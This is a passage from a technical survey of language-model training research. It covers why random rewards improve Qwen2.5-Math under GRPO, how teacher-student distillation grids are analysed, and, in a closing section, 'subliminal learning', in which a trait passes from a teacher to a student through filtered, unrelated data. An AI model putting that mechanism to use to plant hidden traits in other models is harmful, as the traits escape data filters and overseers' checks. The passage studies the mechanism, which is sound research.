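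Researchers have proposed three explanations for why spurious rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math's scores: GRPO's clipping strengthens habits the model already has, the model has an unusually useful habit of reasoning in Python code, and it had already seen the test questions. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues emphasize clipping and conclude that large gains on Qwen can occur without any improvement in capability. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* finds that spurious rewards can also help where there is no contamination, so contamination can't be the whole explanation.

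Models in the same family can also respond differently to random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on the same responses with the same kind of random reward, and one changed more than the other. Since neither checkpoint benefited from writing better training responses, the difference must come from how each model reacts to the updates. The prompt also mattered. When the experimenters replaced the questions with random tokens, training results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came first. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

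## Testing explanations for gains from random rewards

Coin-flip rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points but did not improve OLMo2-7B's. Researchers have offered four explanations for this difference. Training may amplify a useful habit that only Qwen has, or Qwen may have memorized the test. Random rewards may help any model that is already strong on the training questions, or they may help only when those questions are all of one kind. Each explanation predicts that the gain should disappear under different conditions.

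Part of the gain may come from more responses ending in a readable final answer. Shao and colleagues found one in only 78.9% of the untrained model's responses to the official Qwen prompt. If the rest had also been readable, and correct at the same rate, the model would have scored 62.6% instead of 49.4%. The 62.6% figure is probably an overestimate, because a model is more likely to end without an answer when the question is hard.

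### How clipping can favor likely tokens

With coin-flip rewards, every answer has an expected advantage of zero, so the updates should cause no change in the model on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the updates' net direction to clipping in GRPO.

Take one token whose probability was *p* when the model wrote the answer. GRPO maximizes min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)*A*), where ρ is the token's current probability divided by *p* and *A* is the advantage. The gradient, which sets the direction of the update, depends on the sign of *A*:

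- If *A* is positive, the gradient is *A*∇ρ while ρ is below 1.2, and zero above that.
- If *A* is negative, the gradient is *A*∇ρ while ρ is above 0.8, and zero below that.

Write μ for the average contribution of the positive advantages, P(*A* > 0) × E[*A* | *A* > 0]. The advantages average zero, so the negative ones contribute −μ. The expected gradient is then

- +μ∇ρ if ρ < 0.8, because only positive advantages still count;
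- 0 if ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2, because the two contributions cancel;
- −μ∇ρ if ρ > 1.2, because only negative advantages still count.

Without clipping, the expected gradient would be zero everywhere. Clipping pulls a token's probability back when it has drifted out of the range. The range is proportional to *p*, so a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1 before the pull begins, while one at 0.02 can rise by only 0.004. Above *p* = 1/1.2, or about 0.83, the upper limit exceeds 1, so the token can never reach it. Clipping pulls a token at 0.85 up if it falls below 0.68 and never pulls it down. Over many rounds, this should make the model's most likely tokens even more likely.

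The argument is weaker for tokens with probabilities below 0.83. Their probabilities can drift past either limit, and each can rise by the same 20% of *p*. Room to rise further also doesn't mean that training pushes a token's probability upward.

If clipping causes the gain, the gain should disappear without it. To test this, Shao and colleagues either deleted clipping from the code, made one large update per round instead of eight, or generated only enough answers per round for one update. The last two methods work because ρ is always 1 when each round has a single update, so clipping never acts. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and the average probability of the model's tokens stayed flat, whereas it rose with clipping. But the runs with one large update made only an eighth as many updates, which could explain the missing gain. The runs with clipping deleted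 from the code varied so much between seeds that some still reached high accuracy.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* reports the opposite result on the same model and training questions, with the same learning rate, group size and clipping limits. The model sometimes got worse with clipping and often improved without it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens during training. The paper calculates that with 0.1% of tokens affected and answers of 4,096 tokens, the unclipped part of the training signal is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. It concludes that clipping is too weak to teach the model anything.

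The ratio alone doesn't support that conclusion, because with random rewards the unclipped part points in random directions and mostly cancels out over time, while a bias adds up. If each update had noise of size 17 and a bias of size 1, after *n* updates the noise would grow to 17√*n* and the bias to *n*. The two would be equal after 289 updates, and Shao and colleagues' runs had 2,400. The real bias may be far smaller than the bound allows, so this calculation doesn't establish that clipping explains the gains. The conflicting training runs are the more serious objection to that explanation.

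Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also found no consistent gain in 2025. Random rewards could considerably raise or lower a model's reasoning scores under both GRPO and PPO. They then tried GRPO on a bandit problem, a repeated choice among fixed options with no language model involved. GRPO drifted towards the options that the starting policy already preferred, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without clipping, did not. GRPO can therefore favor choices that are already likely, but clipping may not be the cause, because the two algorithms differ in other ways too.

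### The habit of reasoning in code

Making a model's likely behavior more likely raises accuracy only if that behavior tends to produce correct answers. Shao and colleagues identified writing code as a candidate in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python in 65.0% of its MATH-500 responses before training. Nothing ran the code, so the model also predicted its output. The model answered correctly in 60.9% of responses with code and 28.0% of those without. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0% for responses without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with weak or spurious rewards raised the frequency of code to about 90% or more, and random rewards eventually raised it to 95.6%.

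Suppose accuracy with and without code had stayed the same. The rise to 95.6% would then have produced a score of

0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%,

a gain of 10.1 points, or about half of the 21.4. Following individual questions gives the habit a larger share. By step 150 of the random-reward run the score had reached 65.0%, which is a net 78 more correct answers out of 500. The model had switched from words to code on 142 questions, and its accuracy on those rose from 23.9% to 69.0%, or 64 more correct answers. Even so, the switch and the improvement could share another cause.

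Changing the coding habit directly is a better test. Shao and colleagues made every response begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. Without further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6 points and OLMo2-7B's by 1.2. The Llama and OLMo models had not written any code unprompted. This could explain why random rewards help some base models and not others, because training that amplifies existing habits would help a model with a useful habit and do nothing for one without it.

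In the opposite test, a response could earn a reward only if it contained no Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the code explanation predicts. But rewarding incorrect answers still raised the model's MATH-500 score by as much as before, so code can't be the only habit involved. A reward for avoiding repeated text also improved both Qwen2.5-Math models.

The gain in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B is harder to explain. The model wrote code in 92.2% of responses and was less accurate with it (39.9%) than without it (61.5%). Amplifying its habit of writing code should have lowered its accuracy, yet it gained at least 13 points from random rewards. Shao and colleagues present code as a case study, not a complete explanation, and some other habit may have helped this model. However, that explanation is hard to refute unless researchers name the habit before training.

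### Memorized test questions

If contamination explains the gains, random rewards should help on leaked questions but not on new ones. In July 2025, *Reasoning or Memorization?* first checked for leaks by giving models the opening 60% of each problem and letting them continue. The table gives the percentage of problems whose remaining text the model reproduced exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
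|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, against 2.4% for Llama. It could hardly have done this unless the problems were in its pretraining data, and the scores fall to zero on the two tests from 2025. So the problems did leak, but this doesn't show that random rewards work by bringing back memorized answers.

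To test that, the experimenters generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of five or ten steps each and tested it on 300 others. The answers have long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit. This reward was 1 minus half the absolute error and half the relative error, with each error capped at 1. Training with it improved the model steadily, until its typical answer was better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these gains mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

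These results fit contamination but would also fit the other explanations. Ten-step arithmetic with long decimals differs from MATH-500 in difficulty and in the reasoning it needs, so Qwen may have no useful habit to amplify there and may not be a strong model on that task. A cleaner test would use new problems in the style of MATH-500 that the untrained model solves as often as it solves MATH-500 problems.

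*Reasoning or Memorization?* combines contamination and clipping in one explanation. A memorized answer consists of very likely tokens, so clipping would strengthen it once the model had learned the expected answer format. When the experimenters repeated the random-reward run on MATH-500, accuracy rose to roughly what the model scored without a chat template before this training. Training seems to have restored an ability the model already had, but that ability could be recalling answers or working them out.

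In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, including the question. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. The researchers also copied internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the untrained one, layer by layer. This recovered many correct answers up to layers 18 to 20, far fewer from layer 21 on, and almost none in Llama. Scaling certain units in the middle layers could raise or lower the performance gained from training.

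The weak point in Yan and colleagues' experiments is their choice of questions. They treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which includes questions the model got right only because its answer became readable or it switched to code. The experiments are therefore better evidence of where the change happens inside the model than of whether it involves memory. Yan and colleagues also chose MinervaMath as one of their two main tests for contamination because its score changed so much, yet in the table above Qwen completed only 0.4% of MinervaMath problems. Either the completion test misses some leaks or random rewards can help a lot without a leak.

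On LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues used as their clean comparison, accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had, not to memory. Some gain therefore seems possible without leaked answers or information from the reward, although it is much smaller than the gain on MATH-500.

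### Stronger models

*Exploration vs Exploitation* offers model strength as an alternative. Suppose *c* of the *G* answers in a group are correct. With correct rewards, the correct answers receive a combined reward of *c*(1 − *c*/*G*) after subtracting the group average. With coin flips, their expected total is zero. The expected loss from using coin flips is therefore

*c*(*G* − *c*)/*G*.

In a group of 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct, 3 when 12 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. Random rewards therefore do less damage to better models.

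But the formula is symmetric, so a model with only 4 correct answers also loses 3. The paper addresses this by separating two kinds of error, and shows that rewards for wrong answers make up a smaller share of the damage in stronger models. A more basic problem is that the formula compares coin flips with correct rewards, so a model can lose less than another without improving on its untrained version. The experimenters did observe that strong models train more smoothly, and the calculation explains this better than it explains why those models gain.

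The prediction still has some support. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping. Training then became unstable, and the score collapsed at around step 150. The model also improved with clipping, which prevented the collapse. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gained from random rewards on past AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress on them. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained little even from the easier standard training set, although that model may be contaminated too.

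A model outside the Qwen family can therefore gain from random rewards, and a possibly contaminated model can fail to gain. These results are weaker evidence against contamination as the explanation than they seem, because QwQ-32B is a Qwen model and the paper reports signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the Llama base and the distilled model's teacher. The distilled model had also already been post-trained, so its gain doesn't show how random rewards affect a Llama base.

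*Probe with Participation Trophies* separates the effect of response quality from the effect of the model that learns from the responses. It uses two OLMo 2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, and trains each on its own responses and on the other's. The table shows gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, in points, averaged over 16 runs.

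| Responses written by | Gain of the earlier checkpoint | Gain of the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | +2.9 | +13.7 |

Both checkpoints gained more from the later checkpoint's responses, as the strength explanation predicts. But the later checkpoint also gained more than the earlier one from the same responses and rewards, so the quality of the responses can't be the whole explanation. The averages are rough because individual runs varied widely (one raised the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%).

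The test problems were new, so contamination alone doesn't easily explain these gains. The experiment that replaced questions with random tokens used a checkpoint 50 billion tokens into mid-training. When the prompt included an instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The prompt contained no problem whose answer the model could have remembered, so the instruction must have been enough to bring out some useful behavior. These are also OLMo 2 models, so OLMo2-7B's failure to gain on MATH-500 doesn't mean that random rewards never help OLMo.

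### Narrow and broad training questions

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (August 2026) proposed that the effect of random rewards depends on the range of training prompts. On a narrow set, they argue, the model's likely responses recur and some earn rewards by chance, so the model becomes more certain of them. On a broad set, random rewards encourage all kinds of behavior and erode what the model has learned. The explanation for narrow sets is incomplete, because likely responses are also penalized more often by chance. If the algorithm centers the rewards, as GRPO does, something else must make the reinforcement outweigh the penalties.

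Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Training on the mathematics problems raised the model's scores on two mathematics tests, while training on the conversation prompts barely changed one score and lowered the other. The researchers also tracked entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy stayed low with the mathematics problems but jumped at the first training step with the conversation prompts.

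OLMo 3 did not gain from either kind of prompt set. When its SFT checkpoint was trained on 10,000 prompts covering mathematics, code and instruction following, its scores on every test collapsed at around step 400. With 100 mathematics prompts, entropy fell slightly and performance dropped mainly in mathematics. The model's score on grade-school math problems fell from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge fell only from about 65% to 62% and instruction following from 79% to 77%.

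Clay and colleagues conclude that narrow training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which helps Qwen and hurts OLMo. But OLMo 3 solved 86% of the grade-school problems before this training, more than the 65.5% that *SimpleRL-Zoo* measured for untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If narrow training strengthens a model's usual answers, OLMo's score should not have dropped. The drop also counts against the strength explanation, unless the 100 training problems were much harder than the test.

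The narrow and broad sets differ in subject, in size and in how often each prompt repeats, so the experiment can't show which difference matters. Shao and colleagues' run drew 19,200 questions over its 300 rounds and still produced a large gain. Those questions were all mathematics, which suggests the subject matters more than the number of prompts. A set of 10,000 mathematics problems would test this directly.

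### Which explanations fit together

Most of the explanations are compatible with each other. A memorized solution is a likely response, and it may include Python code, since *Reasoning or Memorization?* found unexecuted code in some of the solutions Qwen produced from truncated problems. A strong model's likely responses are mostly right. The training prompts determine which of these responses the model produces during training. Clipping, or some other bias in the algorithm, could then reinforce whichever response is most likely.

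Only the stronger claims conflict. Contamination can't be the only cause if OLMo 2 gains on newly generated problems, and clipping can't be necessary if unclipped runs gain as often as *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports. Gupta and Joshi call the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The two teams that disagree about clipping used the same model and nearly the same settings, but different prompts. Clay and colleagues drew rewards uniformly between 0 and 1 instead of flipping a coin. They also trained OLMo 3 only on responses from the model's current version, so clipping probably played no part in its decline.

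The best-supported explanation for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains on MATH-500 is that training with random rewards brought out abilities and memorized material that the model already had but that the official prompt had partly hidden. Adding placeholder text to the prompt, without further training, helped the model almost as much as random rewards did. It is unknown how much of the gain came from memorization, or which part of the algorithm makes random updates drift in a useful direction.

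One crossed experiment could settle much of this. It would train Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama or OLMo base. Half the runs would use mathematics questions chosen so that the two models have equal solve rates, each under its best prompt. The other half would use the same number of mixed prompts. Within each half, some runs would use clipping and others would not, with equal numbers of updates. The experiment would test every model on MATH-500 and on new problems that its untrained version solves as often as those in MATH-500.

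| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Clipping amplifies likely tokens | Gains appear only with clipping |
| Code habit | Gains appear only where code becomes more frequent, and disappear if responses with code earn no reward |
| Contamination | Qwen gains on MATH-500 but not on the new problems |
| Model strength | Both bases gain about equally from mathematics questions |
| Narrow prompts | Gains appear with mathematics questions but not with mixed prompts |

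The design has eight cells, so five runs per cell would make 40 runs. If each took as much compute as Shao and colleagues' runs, the total would be about 7,700 GPU-hours, less than their original grid used. The unclipped cells would need more than five runs each because their results vary so much between seeds, and testing the code prediction would take a few extra runs with Python banned.

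## Distilling the same reasoning traces into several base models

In reinforcement learning, each base model trains on its own responses, so two base models under the same recipe learn from different text. Distillation removes this difference. A teacher, usually a model that already reasons well, writes out solutions to a set of questions, including intermediate steps and false starts. These solutions are called reasoning traces, and the experimenter fine-tunes every base model, or student, on the same set of them.

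The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method popular in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 together with six smaller models fine-tuned on R1's traces. Four began as Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B to 32B parameters, and two as Llama models with 8B and 70B. No Llama student has a Qwen counterpart of the same size, and the starting models differ in kind, so the six are not a clean column of a cross. The 7B Qwen student began as Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, while the 8B Llama student began as a general-purpose base and the 70B one as a finished chat model. If the 7B Qwen student beats the 8B Llama student, the cause could be the model family or the extra mathematics. With only one teacher, readers also can't tell whether a weak student learns badly from traces in general or only from R1's.

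### The procedure

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, filled in a whole table, with 11 teachers and five base models as students. Their experiment shows the steps:

1. **Choose the questions.** They took 5,000 problems from the harder end of a public collection of competition mathematics.
2. **Collect the traces.** Each teacher answered every question, using up to 31,000 tokens. When a trace ran over the limit, the teacher tried again, up to ten times, which left fewer than 1% of traces cut off.
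3. **Filter them, or don't.** Yang and colleagues kept wrong solutions, which made up between 14% and 22% of each teacher's traces. Removing them would have left each teacher with a different set of questions. An experimenter who filters should keep only the questions that every teacher solved.
4. **Fine-tune every student on the same files.** After a search for each student, they settled on nearly identical settings. The exceptions were a higher learning rate for the smallest student and eight passes through the data instead of ten for the largest.
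5. **Test.** Each trained student made four attempts at every question in MATH-500, one AMC set and two AIME contests, with an output limit of 32,768 tokens.

The students need a long context, because the wordiest teacher averaged about 13,100 tokens per trace.

They ran the whole procedure three times with newly sampled traces, producing 165 trained models. A 7B student took about seven hours on eight H200 GPUs, so training all 165 would have taken roughly 9,000 GPU-hours if that was typical. All five students trained on the same three sets of traces from each teacher, so a set that happens to be unusually good tends to raise that teacher's scores with every student and is less likely to be mistaken for an interaction between teacher and student.

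### Eleven teachers and five students

The table gives each student's average score over the four tests, in percent. Teachers are in rows here because there are so many. "Own score" is the teacher's result on the same tests.

| Teacher | Own score | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 3B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 | 50.4 |
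| QwQ 32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 34.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 31.2 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 82.3 | 72.2 | 23.7 | 48.3 | 56.4 | 33.0 | 46.7 |
| Magistral Small | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
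| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 | 43.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 83.4 | 69.5 | 17.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 24.4 | 40.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 | 38.7 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 | 32.4 |
| Average | | 71.5 | 23.0 | 46.6 | 54.3 | 28.8 | 44.8 |

Yang and colleagues don't split the variance in these scores, but we can from the table. The student averages differ from the overall average by 26.64, −21.86, 1.77, 9.48 and −16.03 points. Squaring these differences, adding them up and multiplying by 11, the number of teachers, gives a sum of squares of about 16,913. The same calculation for the teachers gives 1,602, and the squared residuals of the 55 cells add up to 138. The student therefore accounts for 90.7% of the variance, the teacher for 8.6%, and the interaction, together with any noise, for 0.7%.

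Most of the 90.7% probably has little to do with distillation. The students range from 3B to 14B parameters, and the table doesn't give their scores before training, so some of the spread may predate it. Only one student comes from outside the Qwen family, so the 90.7% can't be used to estimate how much the family matters either. Using gains instead of final scores would change only the students' sum of squares.

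Only the other two sums matter for choosing a teacher. In Yang and colleagues' table, differences between teachers' averages account for 92% of the variation that remains once student averages are removed, although the researchers conclude that the effectiveness of a teacher's traces is "highly student-specific". Giving all five students the traces of Qwen3 4B Thinking, the best teacher on average, would lose at most 0.9 points compared with picking the best teacher for each.

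Their other main finding, that stronger models aren't necessarily better teachers, has much more support. Qwen3 235B Thinking outscores Qwen3 4B Thinking on the tests, yet all five students did better when trained on the smaller model's traces. But this is a main effect of the teacher, so it would look the same if all the students were alike.

A small interaction can still change the order of the teachers. DeepSeek-R1 is second best for Llama 3.1 8B and seventh for Qwen2.5 7B (or sixth, if the 47.8 given for that cell in another of the paper's tables is right). R1 is 4.4 points better than Nemotron for Llama and 3.4 points worse for Qwen2.5 3B. Because the order reverses, no change of scale can remove the interaction. The contrast between the two differences is 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 2.3 if single runs have a standard deviation of 2. This is less convincing than it looks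 because the contrast was picked for its size from the 550 in the grid.

Under the same assumption, with 40 degrees of freedom and three runs per cell, a rough estimate is that noise contributes 40 × 2²/3 = 53 of the 138. Averages over four tests usually vary less than this assumes, so most of the remainder is probably real. Phi-4 accounts for about a third of the 138. Its traces left the 14B student 17.4 points below its average and Llama only 8.5 below. In log-odds, the shortfalls are much closer, at 0.75 and 0.56.

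Whether the teacher and student share a model family explains little of the interaction. The five Qwen teachers beat the other six by 7.1 points on average for Qwen students, and by 5.7 points for the Llama student. Nemotron, which Nvidia built from a Llama model, did about a point worse with the Llama student than the averages predict. One possible reason is that base models largely assign high probability to the same text. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) ranked a teacher's correct solutions by their probability under base students from four families, and the rankings were close to the teacher's. Agreement was highest for students from the teacher's family, Qwen3, and lowest for Gemma 2 2B.

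### The rank-surprisal ratio

Training 165 models is an expensive way to choose a teacher, so Yang and colleagues looked for a measure that needs no training. Their idea is that a useful trace should be unfamiliar enough to teach the student something, but still close to what the student might have written. They measure both from the untrained student's predictions. The surprisal of a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gives it. Its rank is 1 if it is the student's most likely token at that point, 2 if it is the second most likely, and so on. For a whole trace,

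RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal,

and lower is better. A token with a probability of 10% that is the student's second choice has a surprisal of 2.3 and a ratio of 0.87. One with a probability of 0.1% at rank 60 has a ratio of 8.7, because it is too foreign. One with a probability of 95% has a ratio of 19.5, because the student has almost nothing to learn from it. Dividing one sum by the other, instead of averaging the ratios, keeps such near-certain tokens from dominating.

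The figures for Qwen2.5 7B show both ways to fail:

| Teacher | Average rank | Average surprisal | RSR | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.87 | 0.65 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 1.84 | 0.60 | 3.09 | 48.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5.19 | 1.36 | 3.83 | 42.7 |

Nemotron's traces are slightly too predictable, and those of GPT-OSS are full of tokens that this student would hardly consider.

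For each student, the researchers ranked the 11 teachers by RSR and by results, then compared the two rankings. The rank correlation averaged 0.86 in absolute value, against 0.49 for surprisal alone and 0.23 for the teacher's own score. The result depends on the cap of 100, since the correlation falls to 0.70 with a cap of 50 or no cap.

The ratio seems to measure mainly which traces teach well in general, not how well a trace fits a particular student, as one would expect when the table shows so little interaction between the two. Calculating it with Qwen3 14B and using it for all five students still gives a correlation of 0.785. A score that uses no student, based on trace length and the frequency of words such as "check" and "perhaps", reaches 0.65. The ratio also misses the crossing described above, since it ranks R1 above Nemotron for all five students, but Nemotron was the better teacher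 for three of them.

### More traces, or better ones

Yang and colleagues also pooled the traces from all 11 teachers. This gave them 33 traces for each problem, three from each teacher, and they trained students on either a random one or the one with the lowest ratio. In another run, they trained students on 55,000 traces, one from every teacher for each problem.

| Training data | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 3B |
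|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random traces | 70.2 | 22.1 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 27.9 |
| 5,000 with the lowest ratio | 78.6 | 28.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 34.8 |
| All 55,000 | 72.7 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 58.9 | 35.3 |

Selection helped every student by about the same amount, between 6.4 and 8.4 points, but the effect of using more data varied by student. Compared with the 5,000 selected traces, the full set raised Llama by 13.0 points and lowered Qwen3 14B by 5.9. These two effects differ by 18.9 points, far more than anything in the table of teachers.

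With 5,000 selected traces, Llama trails Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size, by 24.7 points, but with 55,000 it trails by only 12.7, so about half of the gap came from Llama needing more training. Yang and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen less reasoning before, while the stronger Qwen students needed only a few good examples to activate abilities they already had. Their results fit that explanation, but the larger set probably also meant many more training steps, so we can't tell from the table how much the new examples helped and how much the extra training did. Training on the 5,000 traces for as many steps would separate the two effects.

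### Shortened traces

Training on long traces takes a lot of compute, and students that learn from them write long answers too. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) tested whether a teacher's traces can be shortened first. Two teachers, Qwen3.5 397B and GPT-OSS 120B, each wrote about 283,000 correct traces on mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. Two other models then shortened the traces to between 9% and 21% of their original length. The 48 runs in the main grid vary the student (four models), the training method (full fine-tuning or LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters) and the training data (full traces, shortened traces or answers alone). One student, GPT-OSS 20B, is a finished reasoning model rather than a base model.

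The table shows accuracy in percent after full fine-tuning, first with full traces and then with those that Llama 3.3 70B had shortened.

| Student | Qwen3.5 teacher | GPT-OSS teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 53.2 → 48.1 | 57.7 → 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 → 66.5 | 75.4 → 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.6 → 83.4 | 86.6 → 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 81.5 → 76.9 | 84.4 → 77.6 |

Full traces did better than shortened ones in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. With the Qwen teacher, the loss from shortening ranges from 3.2 to 5.1 points, but only from 0.20 to 0.28 in log-odds, so there is little sign that it depends on the student. A small dependence would not be detectable with one run per combination.

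Mathematics has one exception. With the Qwen teacher, training on shortened rather than full traces raised Llama's mathematics score from 67.1% to 70.2%, and from 45.8% to 58.1% with LoRA, while Qwen3.5 9B still did slightly better with full traces. Griot and colleagues attribute this crossing to their output limit, not to Llama learning mathematics better from concise reasoning. They stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens, and the Llama students trained on full Qwen traces hit that limit on 6% to 15% of all questions, mostly in long calculations.

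The limit may also explain a conflict between the two grids. In Yang and colleagues' grid, GPT-OSS 120B was the second-worst teacher on average, but here its full traces were at least as good as the Qwen teacher's for every student. Its traces are about half as long, which helps much more under a limit of 8,192 tokens than under one of 32,768. The questions and the competing teachers also differ. Even a clear main effect of the teacher may not carry over to another test.

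### Traces fitted to each student

If suitability matters, traces made for a particular student should work better than shared ones. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this idea. The student first drafts several answers to a question that comes with supporting documents. A larger model then revises the best draft, and is given the correct answer only if that draft was wrong. The method keeps whichever of the draft and its revisions makes an untrained copy of the student most confident of the correct answer.

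The researchers trained four student models on questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several documents, and tested them on MuSiQue and a similar benchmark, 2Wiki. Each comparison method selects from a larger model's own traces, using either the trace to which the student assigns the highest probability or the one with the lowest RSR. Scores are the percentage of 1,000 questions answered exactly correctly.

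| Student | MuSiQue: fitted | Most probable | Lowest RSR | 2Wiki: fitted | Most probable | Lowest RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 58.0 | 51.9 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.4 | 54.6 | 56.8 | 68.6 | 60.0 | 62.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 55.9 | 54.5 | 54.2 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 60.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.8 | 57.1 | 55.1 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 68.0 |

Fitted traces won seven of the eight comparisons, but on 2Wiki their lead over the most probable traces ranged from −0.5 to 8.6 points, depending on the student. RSR beat plain probability in only three of eight comparisons, so its advantage in mathematics may not extend to other tasks.

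This grid is weaker evidence about base models than its layout suggests. The students were probably chat models. The rewriting model was Qwen3 14B for the Qwen students and a Gemma model for the Gemma students, and the prompts also differed by family. Comparisons of methods within one student are sound, but a difference between families could come from the rewriter.

A test on Qwen3 8B alone gives better evidence for fitting traces to the student. When the rewriter wrote a fresh explanation without seeing the student's draft, the 2Wiki score fell from 68.6% to 48.3%. But drafts might help the rewriter for reasons unrelated to this particular student. A direct test would train Gemma on the traces fitted to Qwen, and Qwen on those fitted to Gemma, then calculate the home advantage.

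### Hidden traits and shared base models

The match between teacher and student matters far more when distillation passes on a trait through unrelated data than when it teaches mathematics. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers came to prefer owls too, even though filtering had removed anything related to the trait. The effect also occurs with code and written reasoning, but mainly when the teacher and student start from the same weights, as two copies of one base model do.

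Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The prompt shifts the teacher's internal activations in a fixed direction, which subtly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can best reproduce those numbers by learning the same shift, and so acquires the preference too. In another model, the same direction represents something else. To test this, they shifted the activations of Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B, each along its own direction for a trait, and measured how well each model then predicted text that it or the other model had written under a prompt for that trait. The shift reliably helped each model predict its own text. It helped less reliably with the other model's text, and it made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

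Suppose a trait passes only between copies of the same model. In a two-by-two table of teachers and students, the trait then has strength *t* in the two matching cells and zero in the others. Every row and column averages *t*/2, so both main effects are zero and all the variation is interaction, with γ = ±*t*/2. This is a crossing interaction because each model is the better teacher for itself, and Tukey's test would not detect it at all.

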